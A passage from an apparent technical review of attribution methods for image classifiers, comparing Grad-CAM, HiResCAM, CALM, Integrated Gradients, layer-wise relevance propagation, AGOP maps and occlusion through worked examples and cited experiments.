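Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The gradient-times-activation rule, already used for the bird maps, skips the averaging and lets each location keep its own gradient:

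G(i, j) = Σₖ ∂q/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduced the name HiResCAM for this rule when it is applied to a convolutional layer.

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient ∂q/∂Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ/Z at every location, so its average αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Both rules then give the CAM divided by Z, apart from Grad-CAM's ReLU, and the usual rescaling for display removes the factor of Z. The two rules also agree with each other when the score is a difference of logits or a probability, because those gradients are the same at every location too. For a ResNet or a DenseNet, after rescaling, the three methods' maps at the last convolutional layer differ only in whether they keep negative values.

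### Where the rules part

Suppose instead that a fully connected layer directly follows the last convolutional layer. With one channel and two locations, activations of 3 and 1, and weights of +2 and −2, the score is 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. Gradient times activation gives the locations 6 and −2, which add up to the score. The average of the two gradients is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 0 and the map is blank, even though the channel produces the whole score.

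Averaging can also credit a location that has no effect on the score. If two locations have weights 4 and 0 and activations 0 and 5, the score is 0, and the second location's activation cannot change it because its weight is 0. The average gradient is 2, so Grad-CAM gives the second location a value of 10. Gradient times activation gives 0 at both locations.

Draelos and Carin's main argument is that a single weight per channel can scale a channel's pattern or reverse its sign but cannot change the proportions within it, whereas a fully connected layer can. They prove that HiResCAM is exact for any network that ends in one fully connected layer, because the gradients there are the layer's weights, and the products of gradients and activations are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. The proof covers only such networks. With two or more fully connected layers, the gradients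 depend on the current activations, and the products need not add up to the score. When the score is itself the product of two regions' activations, as in the earlier example, they add up to twice the score. Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient-based method with a comparable guarantee for every architecture.

The experiments comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM use versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the global average pooling, on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The average distance between a Grad-CAM map and the locations the network used ranges from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the category and network. For HiResCAM the distance is always 0 by definition, because the "locations used" are defined by the same products as its maps. In a survey, crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most categories. Anyone who picks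 a method by how well its maps cover the object would therefore tend to pick Grad-CAM, the less accurate method here.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, ran a test whose correct answer is more independent. They trained a network similar to VGG16 whose last feature map has 14 rows, and fixed all the weights from the bottom nine rows to the next layer at zero. Working back through the convolutions, they found that the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

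The test pictures showed two animals of the same category, one above the other, with the lower one in the dead zone. About 22% of the Grad-CAM maps' magnitude fell in the dead zone. For six other methods that use one weight per channel, the share was between 18% and 56%. This network has more than one fully connected layer, so the proof does not cover it, but HiResCAM still assigned nothing to the dead zone because the blocked rows have zero gradient.

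### From feature locations to image regions

HiResCAM's maps in this experiment had a different fault. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% was cut off from the score. The other 37% was blank even though its pixels could affect the score. The five feature-map rows still in use lie over roughly the top 80 pixel rows but depend on the top 170, so the zeros are correct for locations in the feature map but not for all the pixels underneath.

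An activation's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) shows that three consecutive 3 by 3 convolutions have a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels, and that any layer that moves its kernel more than one step at a time makes the field wider. After dozens of layers, the receptive field can cover most of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless enlarge the map to the size of the picture and overlay it, and nearly everyone has done the same since. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) provides the best defence of this practice. It found that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field like a bell curve, so most of it comes from a fraction of the area. If that were true of every location in every picture, an enlarged map would be blurred but roughly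 in the right place.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked at individual pictures and found larger errors. For each location in a 7 by 7 feature map, they gradually altered the picture to push the activations there towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear given to ResNet-101, some locations depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and background. In a 34-layer face-recognition network, locations depended on pixels close to those beneath them. In deeper face-recognition networks, locations along the top edge depended on the middle of the face.

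This evidence comes from a few example pictures, and the pixels that an optimiser changes to suppress a location's activation may not be the ones that caused it. The evidence is still consistent with the bell curve, which can hold on average over many pictures even when single locations in single pictures differ greatly from it. A contribution map always describes a single picture, so the average is a weak guide to it.

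The grid is also coarse. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers a block of 32 by 32. The smooth outline displayed around a bird's head comes from interpolating between 49 numbers. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 by 14 grid. With five guesses per picture, the error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the network became worse at classification. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) keeps a separate weight for each location, as HiResCAM does, but combines several layers of different resolution, and reports better localisation of small targets. Earlier layers have more nonlinear steps between them and the score, so the exact sum no longer holds.

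### Patch tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention adds a weighted mixture of all the tokens to each token, so any patch can influence any token from the first layer on. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch, and compute the logits from that token alone. Others compute the logits from the average of the patch tokens.

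*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the CAM formula carries over unchanged to models that average their tokens, with tokens in place of locations. The sum is as exact as before, but it is informative about the image only if each token still represents its own patch, which training does not guarantee.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that tokens in a 12-layer transformer represent their own patches until the last layer, which mixes information across them. They applied the linear layer trained on the class token to one patch token at a time. It classified 75.75% of ImageNet validation images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token. So even a token from an empty corner usually carries the label of the whole image, and a map built on such tokens would show evidence almost everywhere. In a transformer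 that classifies from the class token alone, the final patch tokens have no effect on the logits, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM then has to use an earlier layer, where it no longer reduces to CAM.

In larger vision transformers, some tokens lose information about their patches well before the last layer. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without labels. About 2% of its patch tokens are outliers with far larger values than the rest, mostly in uniform areas of background. A simple classifier could recover a token's position in the picture 22.8% of the time from outliers and 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens. Yet a classifier given a single outlier token identified the bird species in CUB-200 photographs with 84.9% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary token. A contribution map that gives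 such a token a high value therefore highlights a patch of background, such as sky, even though the token's information about the species came from the bird.

To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues add spare tokens, called registers, for the network to use as storage. The outliers disappeared in all three kinds of transformer they trained this way. But *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the network may then take its information about the whole picture from the registers instead of the patches. Registers don't correspond to any location in the picture, so a tidier map may leave out evidence that they hold.

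*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces the outliers to patch tokens that take in too much from the class token. In a 24-layer version of DINOv2, the patch tokens' attention to the class token rises around layers 13 to 15, before the outliers grow large. Blocking this attention in 100 test images shrank the outliers by 76% and cut the class token's attention to them by about 60%. This is good evidence that the attention is a cause, though probably not the only one, since the outliers were still more than twice the size of ordinary tokens.

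Readers often cannot tell whether these issues affect a published map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of the literature, found that papers commonly fail to state which tensor they used or how they handled the tokens. Some papers multiply gradients by attention weights, without any channel weights, and still call the result Grad-CAM.

### CALM: a new classifier with a defined map

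Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, have a different complaint, which is that nobody can say in plain words what a CAM value means. Their best attempt is that it is the feature value at a location, before pooling and softmax, on a scale set by the largest value in the picture. They call this "hardly communicable even to experts". They also argue that CAM breaks three axioms that an attribution method should satisfy:

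- **Implementation invariance:** two classifiers that always give the same output should have the same maps. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities alone but changes the CAM.
- **Sensitivity:** a location should get zero if and only if the output doesn't depend on it. CAM's display step gives zero to every location with a negative value, or to the lowest one, depending on the scaling.
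- **Completeness:** the values should add up to the output, which Kim and colleagues take to be the probability. The rescaled values don't.

The first objection is the shared-term problem again, and a difference map avoids it. The other two are mostly objections to the rescaling. Before rescaling, a CAM sums to the logit and keeps its negative values. The axioms are therefore more of a problem for the rescaled picture that people usually look at than for the sum behind it.

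Kim and colleagues' replacement, class activation latent mapping (CALM), changes the end of the network. One branch outputs p(z | x), the probability that the cue for recognising picture x is at location z. Another outputs p(y | x, z), the probability of category y if the cue is there. The map is their product, p(y, z | x), and the classifier's output is the sum of the map:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

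If two locations have cue probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and give Cardinal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the map's values are 0.72 and 0.10, and the classifier's output is their sum, 0.82. An ordinary network averages over locations and then applies softmax, whereas CALM applies softmax at each location and then averages the results, weighted by p(z | x).

No one labels the cue's location, so the network has to learn it from category labels alone. Kim and colleagues train it in two ways. The first directly maximises the probability of the correct category. The second, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the network's current estimate of where the cue is as a target for the next update.

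"Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution" tests the maps on 191 pairs of bird species from CUB-200 that differ in at most three body parts. For each pair, it subtracts one species' map from the other's and measures how well the result picks out the pixels of the differing parts. CALM with EM training scores 34.3, CAM 29.6, and the best of four gradient methods 21.4. But CALM with direct training scores only 27.3, below CAM, even though its map is defined the same way as with EM training. The improvement therefore comes from EM training, not the definition. CAM and CALM maps also come from different networks, so some of the difference may come from what the networks learned.

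The change usually costs accuracy, as Kim and colleagues report:

| Classifier | CUB-200 | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| CALM, EM training | 71.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| CALM, direct training | 59.6% | 70.9% | 70.6% |

Kim and colleagues call the trade-off between interpretability and performance unavoidable, although EM training slightly improved accuracy on the birds. The gain in interpretability is a map in units of probability, and such maps can be added. For example, summing the maps of all 200 species gives p(z | x), the likely location of a cue for any bird.

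The definition assumes that the cue is in one place, so it cannot express that the head and wing mattered only together. Its values are never negative, so evidence against a category can appear only when one map is subtracted from another. As with CAM, z is still a location in the last feature map, which Kim and colleagues enlarge to the size of the picture by interpolation. Their argument that CALM satisfies sensitivity is valid for these locations but not for pixels.

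CALM is of little help in explaining a classifier already in use, because its maps explain the CALM network instead. On ImageNet, the accuracy gap means that the EM version and the ordinary network must disagree on at least 4.1% of pictures, and where they agree, they may do so for different reasons. A hospital asked why its software flagged a particular scan last year cannot answer with a map from a replacement network. The same objection applies to Zhou and colleagues' rebuilt VGG and to *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026), which designs a network so that averaging the last feature maps assigned to a category directly gives that category's Grad-CAM map.

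Someone still choosing a classifier might reasonably give up a few points of accuracy for one whose output is the sum of its own map. But if an existing network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, it already allows a clear statement without retraining. In the bird example, the head location supplies all 2.25 of the gap between the Cardinal and Summer Tanager logits. A logit difference is less intuitive than a probability, but the statement is exact and describes the network that made the decision.

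## Dividing the score among pixels

Global average pooling allows a logit to be divided exactly among the positions of the last feature map, but not among the input pixels. The network contains no sum with one term per pixel, so a pixel map must either use a rule to divide the score or show a quantity other than each pixel's share.

### The input gradient

The simplest pixel map shows the gradient of the category score with respect to the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given picture I₀ it behaves roughly like a linear function:

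S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass through the network produces w. For each pixel, the map shows the largest of the absolute gradients for its red, green and blue values.

A bright pixel in this map is one where a small change would move the score a lot, though the absolute value doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall. This local sensitivity doesn't imply that the pixel contributed to the score. A linear classifier has the same weights for every picture, so its gradient map is the same whether the picture shows a cardinal or an empty sky. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which suggests much more than the calculation supports.

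Simonyan and colleagues expected sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. They used the maps as the starting point for a segmentation algorithm, entered an ImageNet contest for locating objects, and had an error of 46.4% with five guesses per picture. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner, unlike them, had trained on marked object locations. This is good evidence that gradients carry information about where objects are, but gradients still aren't shares of the score.

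A gradient can even be zero for an input that produced the whole score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar would happen in a bird classifier whose cardinal score reaches its maximum once the picture shows enough black mask. Beyond that point, slightly more or less mask would not change the score.

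The zero correctly measures local sensitivity, but it is wrong as a share of the score. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if a picture and its reference differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get some credit. They call this property "sensitivity", which is confusing because maps of local sensitivity lack it.

### Integrated Gradients

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids the flat region by measuring the gradient all the way from the reference image to the picture. With a black reference x′, the path is a series of pictures that brighten steadily from black to the original x. At each point on the path, the method computes the gradient of the score F for every pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients over the path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

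IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the saturated function, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives the input a credit of 1, which equals the full increase in the score.

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points:

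IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

The saturated function gets a credit of 0.8 with 5 points and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is off.

The check works because Integrated Gradients has completeness, and the proof is short. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at a point on the path. By the chain rule,

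g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the pixels' credits sum to g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

The proof needs a gradient along the path, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that networks with ReLU or max functions do not always have one. This rarely matters, because a path usually crosses a kink at a single point, which adds nothing to the integral. But the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink of max(x₁, x₂), so the credit each input receives depends on the gradient the software assigns there.

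The method does not require pixels, and Wang and Vasconcelos also apply it to a feature tensor. In the bird example, the gradients of the logits are constant, so Integrated Gradients reproduces the logit maps. For the Cardinal probability, it assigns the head the full rise of 0.40 instead of 0.19, because it also includes the steeper part of the path, where the classifier's prediction is still uncertain.

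### What the reference leaves out

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference image that contains no signal and has a score near zero. A low score is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change can lower a picture's score for one category to zero, and traces of that change would then appear in the map. They use a black image, and note that random noise would also qualify but that black may give cleaner edges.

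With a black reference, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit, however strongly the score depends on it. Sarpong and Commey list this as an axiom called missingness, under which a feature equal to its reference value must get zero. This is a serious drawback for a photograph of a cardinal, because the bird's face mask is black. The credit has to go to lighter pixels, such as the red feathers around the mask. With a white reference, the mask could receive credit, but white pixels could not.

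The reference also affects the sign of a pixel's value. Sundararajan and colleagues mapped how a network graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them. They inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. But with a black reference, a negative value means that brightening the pixel from black to its actual level lowered the score on average. A network that treated a dark interior as a sign of disease would produce the same negative values, and it would then be wrong to read them as evidence against disease.

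The reference also affects how credit is divided between features that act in combination. For a score equal to the product x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1, Sarpong and Commey compute credits of ½ and ½ from the reference (0, 0). From the reference (1, 0), the credits are 0 and 1 because only x₂ changes along the path. Both results are correct because they explain changes from different starting points.

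Even with the reference fixed, the path from it to the picture must be chosen. Any smooth path gives complete credits, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight one is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that averages over several paths can also preserve symmetry, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that may not preserve symmetry but satisfies all the other axioms.

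Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the choice with the score min(x₁, x₂), for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from (0, 0), along which x₁ is always the smaller, so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the orders in which features can switch from reference to picture, and give each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Completeness does not make a feature's credit equal to the effect of removing it. Setting x₂ back to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0, even though its credit under Integrated Gradients is 0.

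### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score without a path. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the score at the output and pass it down one layer at a time, keeping the total the same in every layer. They call this quantity relevance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares it to electric current, because the amount entering a junction must equal the amount leaving it.

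Conservation alone allows many divisions, including useless ones. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that nothing can ever count against it. Their more sensible rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, aᵢ is the activation of input i, and wᵢₖ is the weight between them. The relevance of a neuron in the lower layer is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons above it.

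Two small networks from Sundararajan and colleagues' appendix show the rule at work:

N₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

N₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

They have the same output for every pair of inputs. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1.

In N₁, the two inner neurons have activations of 2 and 1 and contribute 2 and −1 to the output neuron. These contributions sum to 1, so the output's relevance of 1 splits into 1 × 2/1 = 2 and 1 × (−1)/1 = −1. Each inner neuron has only one input and passes all its relevance to that input, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. In N₂, the inner neurons contribute 3 and −1, which sum to 2 before the network subtracts the constant, so the relevance splits into 3/2 = 1.5 and −1/2 = −0.5.

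The same function thus has two different LRP maps. Sundararajan and colleagues take this as a violation of implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients satisfies that axiom because a function's gradient does not depend on its implementation.

The disagreement comes from the constant. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a version of the rule that includes the constant in the denominator, along with a small number ε that prevents division by zero. The constant then keeps a share of its own. Another version, which *EVO-LRP* (2025) sets out, handles positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 passes relevance along positive contributions only. Ignoring the tiny effect of ε, the credits for x₁ and x₂ are:

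| Method | N₁ | N₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| LRP, constant gets no share | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| LRP, constant keeps its share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Giving the constant its share makes the two maps agree, and here they also equal the gradient times the input. But the inputs' credits now add up to 2 instead of 1, because the constant holds the remaining −1. The positive-only rule is complete and consistent in this example, but its map doesn't show that x₂ lowers the score. Calling a map "an LRP map" therefore doesn't fully describe it, since the choice of rule can determine whether negative evidence appears.

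### Attention weights and relevance in transformers

Self-attention in a vision transformer gives every token a weight, but this weight is only one factor in the token's contribution. The contribution also depends on the token's content, which the network stores in a separate value vector, and on how later layers use that content. A map of the class token's attention weights is easy to produce, but it leaves out these other two factors.

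Suppose the bird classifier averaged its locations using attention weights of 0.8 for the background and 0.2 for the head. The background's activations are zero, so it would contribute 0.8 × 0 = 0 to the Cardinal logit, while the head would contribute 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. An attention map would still highlight the background. The map would also be the same for Summer Tanager, even though the head would contribute 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 to that logit. As *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes, a token can receive high attention without mattering for the category.

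Attention rollout is meant to trace attention through the whole network. It averages the weights over the attention heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the skip connection that carries each token forward, and multiplies the resulting matrices. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that the result does not depend on the category and cannot distinguish support from opposition, so contributions that should cancel may add up instead. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) criticises rollout for ignoring skip connections and nonlinear activations. The identity matrix does represent skip connections, so that part of the criticism is slightly unfair, but the matrix gives them the same weight whatever the tokens contain.

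Chefer and colleagues use relevance instead, which requires changes to LRP. An ordinary layer multiplies activations by fixed weights, but an attention layer multiplies attention weights by values, both of which depend on the picture. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, and the usual rule gives a relevance of 6 to each, 12 in all. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two amounts to add up to 6 again, which here gives 3 to each, a reasonable but arbitrary split.

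Skip connections cause a different problem because they add two sets of activations. The total relevance stays constant, but the parts can become very large. If a skip connection carries 101 and the attention layer adds −100, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. Rescaling changes these to about 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the numbers stable, but the attention layer, which nearly cancelled the signal, now appears to support it almost as much as the skip connection does.

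The final map is even further from a division of the score. In each layer, Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients, average the positive products over the heads, and add the identity matrix. They then multiply the layers' matrices together, as in rollout, and read the map from the class token's row. The gradients and relevance make the map specific to a category, which is a clear improvement on raw attention. But its values are not shares of the logit, and it leaves out evidence against the category. Chefer and colleagues say openly that they prioritize doing well on accepted benchmarks and avoiding disputes about what relevance should mean.

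AttnLRP later added propagation rules specific to the components of attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the graph of operations that deep learning software already records for computing gradients, so the method is not tied to one architecture.

### From pixels to regions

People usually want a value for a region, such as a bird's head, rather than for a single pixel. The obvious way to get one is to add up the values of the region's pixels. The meaning of the total depends on the method that produced the pixel values.

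*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader treat each pixel's credit as a portion of the change in score, so the sum of a region's credits is its share of that change. The totals for regions that cover the picture without overlapping add up to the whole change, and merging two of these regions adds their totals. If each region had a single dial that faded it from the reference to the picture, and Integrated Gradients used the dials as its features, each dial's credit would equal the sum of the credits for that region's pixels.

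Sundararajan and colleagues use sums of this kind for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms together contribute 46% of the score, and all other pairs contribute −3%.

Sums can still mislead when positive and negative values cancel. The retinal lesions, with positive edges and negative interiors, might have totals near zero even if they dominate the prediction. Adding absolute values would prevent the cancellation, but the result would no longer be a share of the score. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately is safer.

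XRAI automates the step from pixels to regions. It cuts the picture into overlapping segments of several sizes and computes Integrated Gradients from both a black and a white reference, so that neither black nor white pixels automatically get zero credit. It then adds segments to the map in order of their credit per pixel, counting only pixels that the map does not yet include. Dividing by area stops large segments from ranking high merely because they are large, but it also means that the top-ranked region may not have the largest share of the score. If a head has a total credit of 2 over 400 pixels and a wing has 1 over 100, XRAI ranks the wing first, at 0.01 per pixel against 0.005.

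Each map that lacks completeness needs its own interpretation. The sum of absolute gradients over a region, taken over all three colours, approximates the largest change in the score that could result from altering every value in the region by one small unit. This is a useful measure of the score's sensitivity to the region, but it doesn't give the region's share of the score. In LRP with shares for the constants, the regions' totals may add up to more or less than the score, as when they add up to 2 for an output of 1.

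Rescaling can make a sum meaningless even if the original map was complete. Wang and Vasconcelos, for example, subtract each map's smallest value and then divide by its largest. When the smallest value is negative, the subtraction adds the same amount to every location, so larger regions gain more simply because they contain more locations. Regional sums should therefore use the values from before rescaling.

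### The dispute over axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they doubted that experiments could identify the right map. If changing the highest-ranked pixels has a surprising effect on the score, the cause may be a bad map, a flaw in the model, or the unnatural image that the change produced. Axioms avoid this problem by ruling out methods without such a test. For example, linearity requires that the map for a weighted sum of two scores be the same weighted sum of their maps. A method with this property gives the same contrastive map whether one subtracts the two logits before computing the map or computes a map for each and then subtracts.

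Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. In one of their arguments, a classifier gives every picture a score of 5. No pixel affects the score, so each should get 0, but completeness without a reference would require the pixels' values to add up to 5. The example shows why an attribution always needs a stated reference. LRP has trouble with constants for the same reason, since it distributes the score itself instead of a difference between two scores. One of Bach and colleagues' examples spreads a linear classifier's constant evenly over all the inputs, including any that the classifier ignores.

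Their main theorem concerns methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and assign zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, the map from any such method equals a gradient times the difference between picture and reference, plus a remainder. If similar models also get similar maps, the remainder has an upper limit that grows with the number of features and the model's maximum curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods agree on it exactly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau infer that these methods may share the faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act as an edge detector.

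The theorem is less worrying for image classifiers because its limit is very loose for them, since a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. ReLU networks also have kinks, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing. But the closer the smoothed network comes to the real one, the greater its curvature, and the limit grows without bound. The remainder can matter a great deal. For the saturated function at x = 2, gradient times input gives 0, while the axioms require a credit of 1, as one of the paper's propositions implies.

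Taimeskhanov and Garreau's alternative starts from functions so simple that their attributions seem easy to choose. For two features between 0 and 1, the building block is a function that equals 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If x₁ lies within the rectangle's range for that feature, x₁ gets a credit equal to the rectangle's length in the other direction. The reasoning is that when the rectangle covers nearly every value of x₂, the condition on x₁ does most of the work. Any continuous function is approximately a weighted sum of such blocks, so linearity extends the choice to the whole model. As the rectangles shrink, the credits become

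φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy  and  φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(x, x₂) dx

Each feature's credit is the average score when that feature keeps its value and the other one varies over its whole range.

This has a clear meaning, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. If the score is x₁, and x₁ = 0.2, then x₁ gets 0.2 and the irrelevant x₂ gets 0.5. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 from both gives the much more sensible values −0.3 and 0. The framework allows this correction because it accepts any positive or negative weights over the possible inputs. Building up from simple functions therefore still requires choosing a reference, in the form of these weights, and a choice that seems natural can give a poor answer.

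Sarpong and Commey cite an impossibility theorem to argue that which of two maps is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right if the question is only "which pixels mattered?" Once someone specifies the score, the reference and the kind of change, only some maps answer it.

### Adding the training set to the gradient

Some recent methods leave the axioms aside. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, uses the average gradient outer product, a matrix that summarises a network's gradients over its training pictures. Its diagonal holds one number per input value, which is the average squared gradient:

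dⱼ = (1/n) Σₛ (∂f/∂xⱼ at training picture s)²

AGOP-Global displays these numbers directly, so its map is the same for every picture. AGOP-Weighted multiplies each absolute gradient for the current picture by √(dⱼ / max d), which favours pixels to which the network is usually sensitive. Neither method uses a reference or satisfies completeness, and both discard the sign. AGOP-Global measures local sensitivity over the training set, while AGOP-Weighted measures it for the current picture with a correction from the training set.

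Katakam tested them on 8 by 8 pixel images containing a four-pixel shape, either a T or an L. The shape is brighter than the background in the linear task and scales the background's values in the multiplicative task. In another task, it moves and rotates. Katakam also used rendered scenes from CLEVR-XAI, in which a ResNet-18 judged whether most objects were metal or rubber. Each score is the area shared by the marked pixels and the true shape or objects, divided by the total area they cover. SmoothGrad, one of the comparison methods, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

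| Method | Linear | Multiplicative | Moved and rotated | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |

The AGOP methods do best when the shape stays in the same place, which is when an average over the training set is most informative. When the shape moves, Integrated Gradients does much better than they do, and AGOP-Global is barely better than chance. AGOP-Weighted does beat Integrated Gradients by 18% on CLEVR-XAI, as Katakam reports, but a random map does just as well as AGOP-Weighted there.

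Overlap with the true shape is also an imperfect test of what the network used. On the multiplicative task, AGOP-Global's overlap is seven times that of Integrated Gradients. But when Katakam deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.453 for AGOP-Global and 0.460 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better). Integrated Gradients may have marked pixels that were outside the shape but that the network still relied on.

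## Measuring what happens when regions are removed

One can also measure a region's contribution by removing the region, running the classifier again and comparing the two scores, rather than dividing one score among regions by a rule. Both scores are actual outputs of the classifier, and the method does not need gradients or activations. The difference between the scores still depends on which other regions remain in the image and on what replaces the removed one.

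### Covering one region at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at every position. They used this procedure, known as occlusion, to test whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball".

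In another photograph, the lettering on a car produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The region that produces the strongest activation is therefore not always the one the decision depends on most.

An occlusion value is a removal effect, measured as the fall in the score when grey replaces one square of the image and the rest stays the same. The value is negative if the score rises instead. Selvaraju and colleagues found regions of a photograph with negative values for "tiger cat", and suggested that these regions may contain other categories that confuse the classifier.

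The size of the square also affects how sharp the map is and what it measures. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A small square on a bird's wing hides a few feathers, and the classifier can still use the rest. The map may therefore be close to zero all over a wing whose complete removal would change the label, so adding up the effects of the small squares doesn't give the effect of removing the whole wing.

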